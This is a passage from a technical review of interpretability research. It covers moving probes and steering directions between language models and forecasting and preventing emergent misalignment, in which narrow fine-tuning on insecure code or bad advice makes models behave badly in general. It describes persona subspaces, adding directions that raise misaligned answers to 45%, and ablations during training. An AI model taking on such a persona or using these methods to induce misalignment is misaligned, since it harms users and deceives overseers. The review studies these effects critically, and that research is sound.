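Sadeghi and Becker first showed that the best probe and the best steering direction are different vectors, even inside one model. They compared the best probe for truth with the mean difference, which is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. When both disturbed unrelated text equally, the probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. In Gemma, the mean difference was almost useless as a probe but still steered the model. They therefore moved each model's best probe for reading and its mean difference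 for steering. Todd and colleagues had a related problem with probes in their line-break task.

The table shows each transferred vector's performance as a share of the recipient's own. For probes, this is the share of accuracy above chance, where accuracy is the probability that a text with the property scores higher than one without it.

| Donor → recipient | Truth, probe | Truth, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
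|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes kept more than steering directions in 11 of the 12 comparisons. But the recipients' own probes are nearly perfect, so a probe can lose much of its ability to separate the two groups before its accuracy falls much. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79%, and they kept more than steering directions in 9 of the 12 comparisons. There are also only three models, so a peculiarity of one affects many comparisons. The pattern was the same for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question at all. Probes kept 89% to 96%, and steering directions had 30% to 79% of the recipient's own effect.

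The choice of rule had a large effect. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their accuracy above chance with the probe rule, but between −10% and 17% with the steering rule. Gemma's steering directions, moved into the other two models, had 62% to 81% of the full effect with the steering rule and almost no useful effect with the probe rule.

A transferred direction can steer a model without resembling the model's own direction. The sentiment directions transferred to Gemma from the other two models had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they steered Gemma about 70% as well as the mean difference did. Most of Gemma's mean difference probably has nothing to do with sentiment. Similarly, Qin and colleagues found that nearly unrelated weight differences changed the model's behaviour in much the same way.

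Some of the loss in steering may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the question-and-answer texts and reviews. The failed transfer of reasoning directions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may also be partly due to the mapping.

These experiments use one layer from each model, usually at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to learn which layers correspond. For each prompt, the network gives every donor layer a weight for each recipient layer, computes the weighted sum of the donor's activations, and converts it to the recipient's coordinates. The conversion includes a small non-linear network, so it is more flexible than a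 matrix.

They trained the map on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs among seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Early layers mostly matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, but each recipient layer drew on a band of neighbouring donor layers. Restricting each recipient layer to a single donor layer made the converted activations less accurate. They also took a probe that detects when one model is about to give a false answer and applied it to a second model's converted activations. On four datasets, the probe worked better with this map than with any other they tried, including maps that matched layers by relative depth.

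### Replacing a model's vocabulary

Researchers can also move a model's table of token embeddings to another model. Embeddings are easier to compare than activations, because researchers don't have to choose a layer and many tokens appear in both models' vocabularies.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared models within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of 20,000 token embeddings in each model, then correlated these similarities between models to check whether tokens that are close together in one are close together in another. The correlations were high for most GPT-2 and Llama 3 models but low for Gemma 2. Some larger Llama models have separate embedding tables for reading and predicting tokens, and only the table for predicting tokens matched those of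 other models.

Lee and colleagues then fitted a map on 100,000 tokens from the prediction tables and used it to move steering directions for behaviours such as flattery and refusal from small Llama 3 models to the 8B model. They took the directions from middle layers and fitted the map without any activations from those layers, but the transferred directions could still steer the 8B model. Some of the layout of the embeddings must therefore persist deeper in the network.

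A linear map between Gemma 2 models can exist despite the low correlations. Cosines stay the same if one model's space is a rotated copy of the other's, but change if the map also stretches some directions more than others. Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both moved directions between Gemma 2 models using maps that allow this uneven stretching.

Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test, across model families, in *Are All Models Multimodal?*. They replaced the embeddings for much of Gemma-3-4B's input vocabulary with converted embeddings from three unrelated models, leaving all its layers and its prediction table unchanged. For each donor, they fitted a map on 80% of the tokens shared by both vocabularies, converted the donor's embeddings for all the shared tokens, scaled them to the average length of Gemma's embeddings, and wrote them into Gemma's input table.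 They then gave Gemma two multiple-choice tests, one on everyday physical knowledge (chance is 50%) and one on choosing a sensible continuation (chance is 25%). Each cell gives the two scores in that order.

| Donor | Shared tokens | Fitted linear map | Fitted rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Gemma) | | 78.7% / 57.5% | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 82,663 | 77.5% / 56.4% | 53.9% / 28.0% | 49.8% / 25.8% |
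| SmolLM2-1.7B | 45,554 | 76.8% / 56.7% | 51.6% / 26.1% | 50.0% / 25.0% |
| Phi-2 | 44,975 | 74.2% / 49.3% | 56.4% / 27.9% | 48.5% / 25.8% |

With a fitted linear map, Gemma worked almost as well on another model's embeddings as on its own. Random rotations reduced it to chance, as did inserting the donor's embeddings without a map, so the tests depend heavily on the replaced tokens. Between 62% and 72% of the tokens in the test questions had been used to fit the map, and another 12% to 18% were replaced but held out from the fitting. When the search was limited to held-out tokens, the map matched at least 97% of them correctly, so it can't simply have memorised the tokens used to fit it.

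The fitted rotations also found the right match for about 98% of held-out tokens but left Gemma close to chance on the tests, so a map can pass a matching test and still be useless to the model. Scores also fell to chance, even with the good maps, when Kielian and colleagues gave every converted embedding a length of 1, about 2% of the normal length. Centring the rotated embeddings and adding Gemma's average embedding improved the results. With Phi-2 as the donor, the score on the physical test rose from 56.4% to 75.3%, so part of the rotations' failure came from leaving out the constant. The constant matters because an embedding is a complete state and not a change to one, so the map has to get its position right as well as its direction.

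The same researchers moved speech input between models and found that a map can work poorly on vectors unlike those it was fitted on. They trained a small adapter that turns recorded speech into input vectors for Gemma-2-2B, which then transcribed it with a word error rate of 3.24%. They then used different maps to convert these vectors for Gemma-3-4B. A map fitted on the vocabulary had worked well for moving the vocabulary itself, but gave an error rate of 264% on speech. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain many extra words. A map trained on the adapter's own output gave 3.22%, but mostly failed with an adapter for a different speech encoder. A map trained on the output of both adapters worked for both.

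This probably explains several of the weaker results, including those for rare-language directions and chat formats, and the poor fit on question-and-answer texts. A linear relation between two models on ordinary text may not hold for every kind of activation, so researchers should fit the map on text similar to what they plan to use the direction on.

### Whether the circuits match

A good map shows that two models hold related information at the chosen layers, but they may have computed it in different ways. For example, both may represent whether a sentence is in German, while one relies on common short words and the other on combinations of letters.

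The evidence for shared circuits comes mostly from models in one family, such as the two GPT-2 models that have the same circuit for the two-name task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The same kinds of component appeared after similar amounts of training at each size. Heads sometimes changed roles later, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. These models all learned from the same data, so they probably agree more than a Llama and a Qwen model would.

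Even within a model family, a feature can have additional effects when it is moved between models. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 Small that makes a later attention head attend more to the first token in the text, which largely switches the head off. When they mapped the feature into GPT-2 Medium, it had the same effect on one attention head, but it also had the opposite effect in that model, reducing attention to the first token.

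The layer maps of Sudakov and colleagues suggest that different families build up information in a similar order, but they don't show that the steps are the same. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information because each layer only adds to the residual stream. So combining several of them could improve a prediction even if one layer had done all the relevant computation.

None of these transfers required the models to share a circuit, because the recipient used its own. A direction for German contains no German vocabulary or grammar. It identifies an ability the recipient already has, and the map converts the direction into the recipient's coordinates. The French result fits this explanation, since a direction from a weaker model brought out an ability that the stronger model already had. The shortened reasoning fits too, because Qwen3-1.7B could already write shorter solutions.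 On school mathematics problems, asking it to be concise cut its token use by 35%, compared with 46% for the direction. In the vocabulary experiment, the donors supplied vectors that identify words, and Gemma's own layers did all the later computation.

Chen and colleagues also ran the earlier layers of a small model, used a map to convert the activations, and had a larger model's later layers finish the prediction. GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.07 on web text and GPT-2 Medium 2.77, but the combination had 3.08. With Gemma-2-2B (2.52) and Gemma-2-9B (2.36), the combination was worse than either model, at 3.28. Some of that increase in loss must come from the map. But even in the GPT-2 pair, where the map did little damage, the larger model's later layers could not make up for what the smaller model had failed to compute.

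## Forecasting broad misalignment before fine-tuning

The transplants all started from a donor model that already showed the behaviour, whereas a forecaster has only the training data and the model before fine-tuning. One side effect worth forecasting is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for its cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training, then tried to forecast and prevent it.

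### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf wanted to capture how the model represents a writer's character, separately from the writer's words. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt. It then read this answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as carefully cautious. The answer had the same tokens both times, so any difference in the activations on those tokens came from the prompts.

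Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Averaging the difference over each answer's tokens at 24 middle layers gave 288 vectors per domain. The four directions that best summarise these vectors span a subspace, which contains every combination of them. Two such subspaces meet at four angles, and their overlap is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

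The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so two random subspaces of this size overlap by 4/5,120, or 0.00078, on average. The persona subspaces of the four domains overlapped by 0.513, 657 times the random average.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anything consistent beats a random baseline in so large a space. Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts about writing style, such as formal or casual, and about topic. The topic subspaces overlapped across domains by 0.455, or 582 times the random figure, and the style subspaces by 0.801, or more than a thousand times. A better test is to compare the persona subspace with the style subspace directly. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of prompt, and the persona subspace overlapped the style one by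 only 0.182 and the topic one by 0.097. The model therefore represents a reckless writer in much the same way in all four domains, and that representation is mostly distinct from style. These results don't show whether fine-tuning uses it.

### A score from the first training step

The untouched model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, and a rate of zero can't show which prompts are closest to changing. Nadaf therefore used a margin that compares two fixed answers to the same question q:

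margin(q) = log-probability of a misaligned answer − log-probability of an aligned answer

The two answers have similar lengths, and both come from models that Turner and colleagues had already made misaligned.

The gradient of the margin lists how fast the margin would rise as each weight increases, and the gradient of the training loss does the same for the loss. Adam, the usual training algorithm, begins by moving every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The first step u, and the score for a question, are therefore

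u = −sign(gradient of the training loss)

score(q) = (gradient of margin(q)) · u

Suppose a model has two weights, a loss gradient of (−0.5, 0.1) and a margin gradient of (3, −2). Then u is (1, −1) and the score is 3 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 5. The score is positive, so the first step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Computing the score requires a sample of the training data (Nadaf used 64 examples) but no training.

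Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and, separately, on the same code presented as teaching material. At six points between step 20 and step 375, the movement of the margin on 75 groups of prompts correlated with the score at 0.77 to 0.80, so the score accounts for about 60% of the variation between groups.

Training to step 375 instead of stopping at step 20 adds little to the forecast. In the models trained on insecure code, the average margin had already risen by 37.4 at step 20, compared with 39.5 at step 375.

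### How much of the forecast depends on the data

Nadaf points out that most of the correlation reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves under any training. The scores for insecure code and for its educational twin correlate at 0.99, and the score from one dataset predicts the movement caused by the other nearly as well as its own. The score was higher for insecure code in 69% of the prompt groups, but the difference was only about 7% of what the two datasets had in common.

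The score also does badly at telling harmful data from harmless data. Scaled as a cosine, it averaged 0.0194 for insecure code and 0.0235 for ordinary harmless chat, so a developer who screened datasets this way would have flagged the chat before the code. The average was higher still, at 0.0317, for insecure code with the answers shuffled among the requests.

Judged answers don't support the forecast either. After training, the insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the models trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is, if anything, the reverse of the forecast order. The margin helps explain why the rates are so low. It started at about −79 on average, so after a rise of 40 the model still prefers the aligned answer on most questions.

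Another problem with treating the forecast as evidence for the mechanism is that its formula doesn't include the persona subspace. The forecast shows that the early direction of training predicts which prompts will move, but not that a persona is the reason.

Other work confirms that the prompt matters a great deal. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's pre-fine-tuning activations on each question to predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variance. They fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so they couldn't have made these predictions before fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on different data also scored differently on the same questions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

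### A forecast from distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made a simpler forecast that needs neither gradients nor a persona. They ran the untouched model on the training prompts and averaged its activations at a middle layer. For each test prompt, they measured the distance from this average:

distance = 1 − cosine(activation on the test prompt, average activation on the training prompts)

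They expected the fine-tuned model to behave worst on the test prompts closest to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a prompt's distance from the training data had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with how evil a language model judged the answers to be. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the prompts close to the training data did not already get worse answers.

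The test used 822 real chat prompts that can be answered harmfully, a much broader set than the eight questions in many studies of emergent misalignment. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise and makes the correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. They also report the best layer for each combination, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts, which give a model more room to misbehave, tended to be closer to the training data. Insecure code did not show this pattern, and the forecast worked there too.

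Distance does not work as a predictor when only the wording of a question changes. For paraphrases and for prompts with random tokens added at the end, its correlation with the change in the answers was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own scores had higher correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, but finding it requires a fine-tuned model.

This forecast is a useful baseline because it predicts only that the model will change most on prompts that resemble its training data. The correlations reported by Nadaf and by Li and colleagues are not comparable, because they come from different prompts and measures of misalignment. Both studies include Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so a direct comparison should be easy to run.

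### Training with the subspace removed

Nadaf's interventions test the persona subspace itself. While fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, Nadaf removed the part of the residual stream that lay in the subspace, at every token in layers 18, 24 and 30:

h becomes h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are up to four perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace at that layer. Nadaf switched the removal off before testing. In a second set of runs, Nadaf left the activations intact and removed the subspace from the weight gradients instead, so the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream could not learn to write along it. The last column shows how often the model still gave the bad financial advice it was trained to give.

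| Treatment during training | Misaligned answers | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| None, training only the two writing matrices | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Same, subspace removed from gradients | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Same, only the subspace kept in gradients | 11.5% | 50.7% |

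Removing the subspace from the activations prevented every misaligned answer and made the answers more coherent. It also reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 25.9% to 0.0% for advice on extreme sports, and from 25.3% to 0.02% after a second pass over the financial data.

The random control is too easy to beat, as were the random attention heads in the repairs of misaligned models. A random four-dimensional subspace contains less than a thousandth of a typical activation, while the persona subspace contains much more. Nadaf did rule out the alternative explanation that the effect comes from the subspace's partial overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character. Misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf left that direction in place and removed only the rest of the subspace.

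The loss of the narrow behaviour is a more serious problem. The training was supposed to teach the model to give bad financial advice, but with the subspace removed it gave none. The intervention may therefore have stopped the training from working, leaving nothing to generalise. A harmless fine-tune appeared to survive the same treatment with a perfect score, but Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale, so any model that gives aligned answers would have passed. Nadaf concludes that the experiment can't show whether the intervention removed a structure for misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

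Turning off the removal for the test may also have contributed. The model could have learned to give bad advice only while part of its activations was missing, and restoring that part would then hide what it had learned. Testing with the removal still on would show whether this happened.

The gradient result is consistent with the finding that blocking the same subspace in the weights had no effect. A layer can write in another direction, which later layers then convert into the persona signal. Nadaf also tried editing the weights after training, by subtracting the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. This brought no improvement, which is unsurprising because the component made up only 0.3% of each change.

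### Adding the subspace to the untouched model

Nadaf ran the opposite test by adding the subspace's main direction to the untouched model while it answered questions. The strength of the added direction is a percentage of the typical length of an activation.

| Strength | Misaligned answers | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
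| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of the answers were coherent at each of these strengths, but fewer than 5% were coherent at a strength of 50%. The highest misalignment rate exceeds the fine-tuned model's 27.7%, so a direction can cause misalignment, even though an average difference between activations had failed to do so in Qwen2.5-7B.

Nadaf computed this direction from descriptions of someone who gives reckless and harmful guidance, and adding it unsurprisingly produces such guidance. This shows that the model can play the character, but not that fine-tuning makes it do so. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model gives better evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. When Nadaf did this at test time, misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, while removing a random subspace left them at 28.2%. The persona subspace therefore accounts for about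 a third of the trained misalignment. The rest either arises through other mechanisms or remains because the removal is incomplete.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similar imbalance in Qwen2.5-32B. They computed a persona direction by prompting the untouched model. Adding it to that model raised misaligned answers to 11.5%, but removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce misalignment. Removing a direction taken from the misaligned model's own answers cut the rate from about 21% to 10%. The first removal acted only at the last layer, which may be too late in the network, but a direction found before training still seems to capture less of what training does than one found afterwards.

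### Two accounts of why bad advice spreads

Nadaf wanted to decide between two explanations of broad misalignment. The inference account says that the model infers from its training data what kind of author wrote it. Someone who gives reckless medical advice is probably reckless about other things, so a model trained on that advice takes on a reckless author's character everywhere. The accumulation account says that training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect other behaviour, so broad misalignment is a by-product of these changes and involves no inference about the author.

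The best support for the inference account comes from experiments that change the apparent reason for the bad data. If a prompt says that the user asked for insecure code as an exercise, the code is no longer strong evidence of its author's character. Nadaf found that such a framing lowered the first-step score about ten times as much as a scrambled version of the same length. Nadaf did not complete the training, but Drake and Eberstadt did so with Qwen2.5-32B. In their runs, a framing of this kind reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to none, and two repeat runs also gave none in 800 answers.

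The accounts also differ on what should happen when the same amount of bad data covers more subjects. Misalignment should increase if the model is inferring what the data's author is like, since recklessness in four fields is stronger evidence than recklessness in one, but it should be diluted if it is a by-product. Nadaf's results are at best weak support for the first account. Training on about 230,000 tokens of bad data spread over four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2, compared with 115.6 when Nadaf trained a separate model on each domain's share and added up their weight changes. But four domains of harmless data raised it almost as much, by 115.2. With the full margin, which also counts the aligned answers, the advantage of training on all four domains together reversed, from 12.6 to −9.2. In written answers, the four-domain model was misaligned 26.9%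 of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15).

A strong inference account predicts that if the model can switch authors freely, there should be a direction in its weights along which it can move with almost no effect on its ordinary predictions. Nadaf found no such direction, and the persona directions in the weights affected predictions about seven times as strongly as random ones.

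The removal experiment fits both accounts, although Nadaf counts it as evidence for inference. Removing the shared directions stopped both the narrow and the broad behaviour, which we should expect if the two share directions for any reason.

Li and colleagues found two further results that a simple change of character doesn't explain. Rewriting the same bad content as code instead of advice made it about half as effective at causing misalignment, although a person who wrote the code would be just as reckless as one who gave the advice. When they took models without fine-tuning and told them to be evil, the answers were about as bad on prompts far from the training data as on prompts close to it (an average correlation of −0.08 with distance, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models). Fine-tuned models may still draw on a persona, but how strongly they express it depends on how much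 the prompt resembles the training data.

### One persona or several

Nadaf also found that three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice had changed in nearly the same direction (0.90 on a scale where random adapters score 0.11). However, all three datasets consist of bad advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the misalignment directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%.

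Code is one of the four domains said to share a persona subspace, but Nadaf's evidence for including it came from describing the writer in a prompt, not from training a model on insecure code. The experiments that removed the subspace used only financial and sports advice, and the forecast used only code. It is therefore unknown whether removing the subspace would prevent the misalignment that insecure code causes.

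### Whether the structure predates instruction tuning

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through instruction and safety training, so Nadaf's subspace might have formed then. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for similar directions in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A model can't follow a system prompt during pretraining, so they described a character called Alex, who wanted, for example, to cause harm, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do. Each direction is the mean difference between continuations that expressed a trait and those that expressed its opposite.

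The directions could be extracted after 0.22% of pretraining. They may form earlier, but the method needs a model that can write coherent sentences. The direction for evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

The early directions could still steer the finished instruction-tuned model, although their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The model therefore kept part of each early direction and changed most of the rest. Preference training (DPO) later made the evil and sycophantic traits harder to bring out but did not remove their directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found much the same in Apertus-8B.

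Drake and Eberstadt found that their misalignment direction could already separate misaligned from aligned answers in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, with a score of about 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. As for where such a direction comes from, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text related to the features that control misalignment in four open models. They mostly found stories about villains and domination. But text on these themes was not enough to make a model misaligned, and the form of the responses also mattered.

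So a persona direction probably exists long before instruction tuning. This evidence doesn't show that Nadaf's subspace exists that early, because nobody has extracted it from the base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also did not fine-tune any model into misalignment.

### Other ways to block a concept during training

A model can still learn the narrow behaviour when a concept is removed during training. Drake and Eberstadt ran the closest replication, removing a misalignment direction while they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, close to the 10.4% with the random direction. Unlike Nadaf, they took the direction from models that had already become misaligned. An earlier method, concept ablation fine-tuning, also used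 directions from misaligned models and cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold. Nadaf notes that adding 100 harmless examples to the training data achieved the same result.

*BLOCK-EM* is harder to reconcile with Nadaf's result, because the narrow behaviour was bad advice in both. The method compares an untouched model with one misaligned by financial advice and picks 20 sparse-autoencoder features that can both cause and repair the misalignment. During a new fine-tune, it adds a penalty whenever training pushes one of these features further in the harmful direction than in the untouched model. Averaged over six domains, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while the model gave the narrow bad advice only 4% less often. Broad misalignment can therefore be separated from the narrow bad advice, and Nadaf's subspace was probably too broad. With longer training, misalignment came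 back through other features, but adding those features to the penalty lowered it again.

Subtracting a misalignment direction during training can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt did this throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which pushes the activations to the opposite side instead of setting their component along the direction to zero. Misaligned answers rose in all three runs at each model size, from 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B. Subtracting random directions caused no increase. The likely reason is that training compensated for the subtraction, and the compensation remained when the subtraction stopped.

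A forecaster also has to know how the developer will train the model. Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, but bad medical advice caused misalignment with both methods. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it uses the persona instead. They also found that the persona direction's effect on the training loss correctly ranks four datasets by how much misalignment they cause under full fine-tuning. But they measured this effect in models that had already been fine-tuned, so it isn't yet a forecast.

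For many models, the right forecast may be that fine-tuning will cause little broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

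## Forecasting which subjects fine-tuning will change

Most developers worry that training a model on one subject, such as mathematics, will make it worse at others, such as engineering or law. They usually learn whether this has happened only by testing the model afterwards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to forecast how much a model's performance in each subject would change before training it.

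Their main training set, LIMO, has 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-9B-Instruct to reproduce the solutions, and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. For each model they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 to 131,072 features at one late layer.

Of these features in Qwen, the 100 that fine-tuning shifted most accounted for 25% of the total shift. Setting the most-shifted features to zero quickly lowered accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random ones had little effect. So a small set of features matters a great deal for the skill, although most of the shift lies outside the top 100.

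### Solved examples in place of training

A forecaster has to find these features without the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from solved examples in its prompt, because earlier studies had found that it resembles fine-tuning in several ways. The researchers recorded the features while the model read a LIMO question, then recorded them again with two other LIMO questions and their solutions placed before the question. Their forecast was the 100 features that differed most between the two recordings.

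In Qwen, 57 of these were also among the 100 that fine-tuning shifted most. Two random sets of 100 from the 28,672 features would share 0.35 on average, but that baseline is too low, because features that stay inactive on mathematics text can't shift in either case, so both lists come from a much smaller pool. The overlap was similar for two other training sets, with 62 features for programming problems and 57 for dialogues about men's mental health.

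A harder control would compare the list for mathematics with the features that training on code shifts. If those also matched well, the method would mostly be finding features that shift easily under any training, a weakness it would share with Nadaf's first-step score. Zhang and colleagues did ask a language model to label the 100 forecast features as mathematics, code or dialogue, and it labelled 93 as mathematics. But they had measured the shifts on mathematics questions, which favours mathematics features.

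Another experiment gives better evidence that the features matter for learning the task. The researchers froze Qwen and trained only five small added layers, each reading 3,000 of the forecast features. Accuracy on a separate mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 76.9%, while the same set-up with random features lowered it to 74.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.3%, so the layers using the forecast features achieved a third of that gain.

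### From features to a score

The second step measures how strongly each subject uses the forecast features. Let h_j(q) be the activation of feature j on question q. Then

shift of feature j = average over training questions of (h_j(q after solved examples) − h_j(q))²

D = the 100 features with the largest shifts

activation score of a subject = average over its questions of the sum of h_j(q), for all j in D

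prompt score of a subject = average over its questions of the sum of (h_j(q after solved examples from that subject) − h_j(q))², for all j in D

The prompt score uses five solved examples from the subject. Suppose a model has three features, we keep the two that shift most, and each set of questions contains one question.

| Text | Calculation | Checking a result | Legal terms |
|---|---|---|---|
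| Mathematics question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, after solved mathematics examples | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineering question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Same, after solved engineering examples | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Law question | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Same, after solved law examples | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The shifts on the mathematics question are 3² = 9, 2² = 4 and 1² = 1, so we keep calculation and checking. The activation score is 2 + 1 = 3 for engineering and 0 + 1 = 1 for law. The prompt score is 2² + 1² = 5 for engineering and 1² + 0² = 1 for law. Engineering scores higher in both versions, so we forecast that it will change more than law. The legal feature is the most active on law questions, but it doesn't affect either score because mathematics examples hardly shift it.

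If engineering has a prompt score of 5 and another subject has a score of 1, engineering won't necessarily change five times as much. The score has no units, and converting it into points of accuracy requires fitting a line to actual changes, which can't be measured before fine-tuning. The score also doesn't depend on how the developer will train the model. Zhang and colleagues made ten passes over the data, but the forecast would have been the same for one pass.

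### Size without direction

The score can't forecast whether a subject will improve or get worse, because it adds up squares, or activations that are never negative. It would be equally high for a subject that gained ten points and one that lost ten. Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they forecast only the size of a change, not its sign. They consider this sufficient because nearly every subject got worse after training on LIMO.

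| Subject | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97% | −9.80% | −9.29% |
| Physics | −5.70% | −5.24% | −0.54% |
| Chemistry | −5.39% | −6.36% | −0.62% |
| Computer science | −0.97% | −4.88% | −3.66% |
| Law | −3.72% | −0.19% | −1.73% |
| Mathematics | −0.89% | −2.89% | +1.41% |
| Biology | −0.42% | +1.53% | −0.56% |

A guess that every subject would get worse would have been right in nearly every case, but that guess comes from experience with such training, not from the features. The same fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.6 points on the separate mathematics test and lowered it on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, so knowing which mathematical features will shift isn't enough to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

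The researchers suggest a use for the score that depends on knowing the direction of change. To protect engineering and law, they added 220 examples from these subjects to the LIMO data, with answers that Qwen had written before fine-tuning. More engineering examples helped engineering a lot, but more law examples hardly helped law, which fine-tuning had harmed little. Splitting the examples in proportion to the two scores gave balanced results, and accuracy on the separate mathematics test was still 80.1%. However, the researchers picked engineering and law because they already knew these had changed most and least. They also compared the final mixture only with LIMO alone, so it is unclear whether an even split would have done worse.

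### How many subjects the correlation rests on

The prompt score correlated with the size of the real changes at 0.77 to 0.81 in the three models. The activation score was less consistent, at 0.71 in Llama, 0.90 in Qwen and 0.60 in Gemma. When the researchers trained Qwen on the programming and mental health data instead, the prompt score's correlations were 0.77 and 0.71.

These correlations apparently use only eight of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, the four that changed most and the four that changed least. With so few subjects, the true correlation could be much lower or higher than the measured one. A measured correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.94 with eight subjects, compared with about 0.27 to 0.90 with 14. The next table gives the standard intervals for the prompt score.

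| Model | Correlation | Interval with 8 subjects | Interval with 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 0.17 to 0.96 | 0.43 to 0.93 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.14 to 0.96 | 0.40 to 0.92 |

Zhang and colleagues instead give a spread of ±0.01 from three runs and conclude that the correlations are statistically significant. The spread shows that repeating the experiment on the same subjects gives the same answer, but not that the forecast would work on other subjects.

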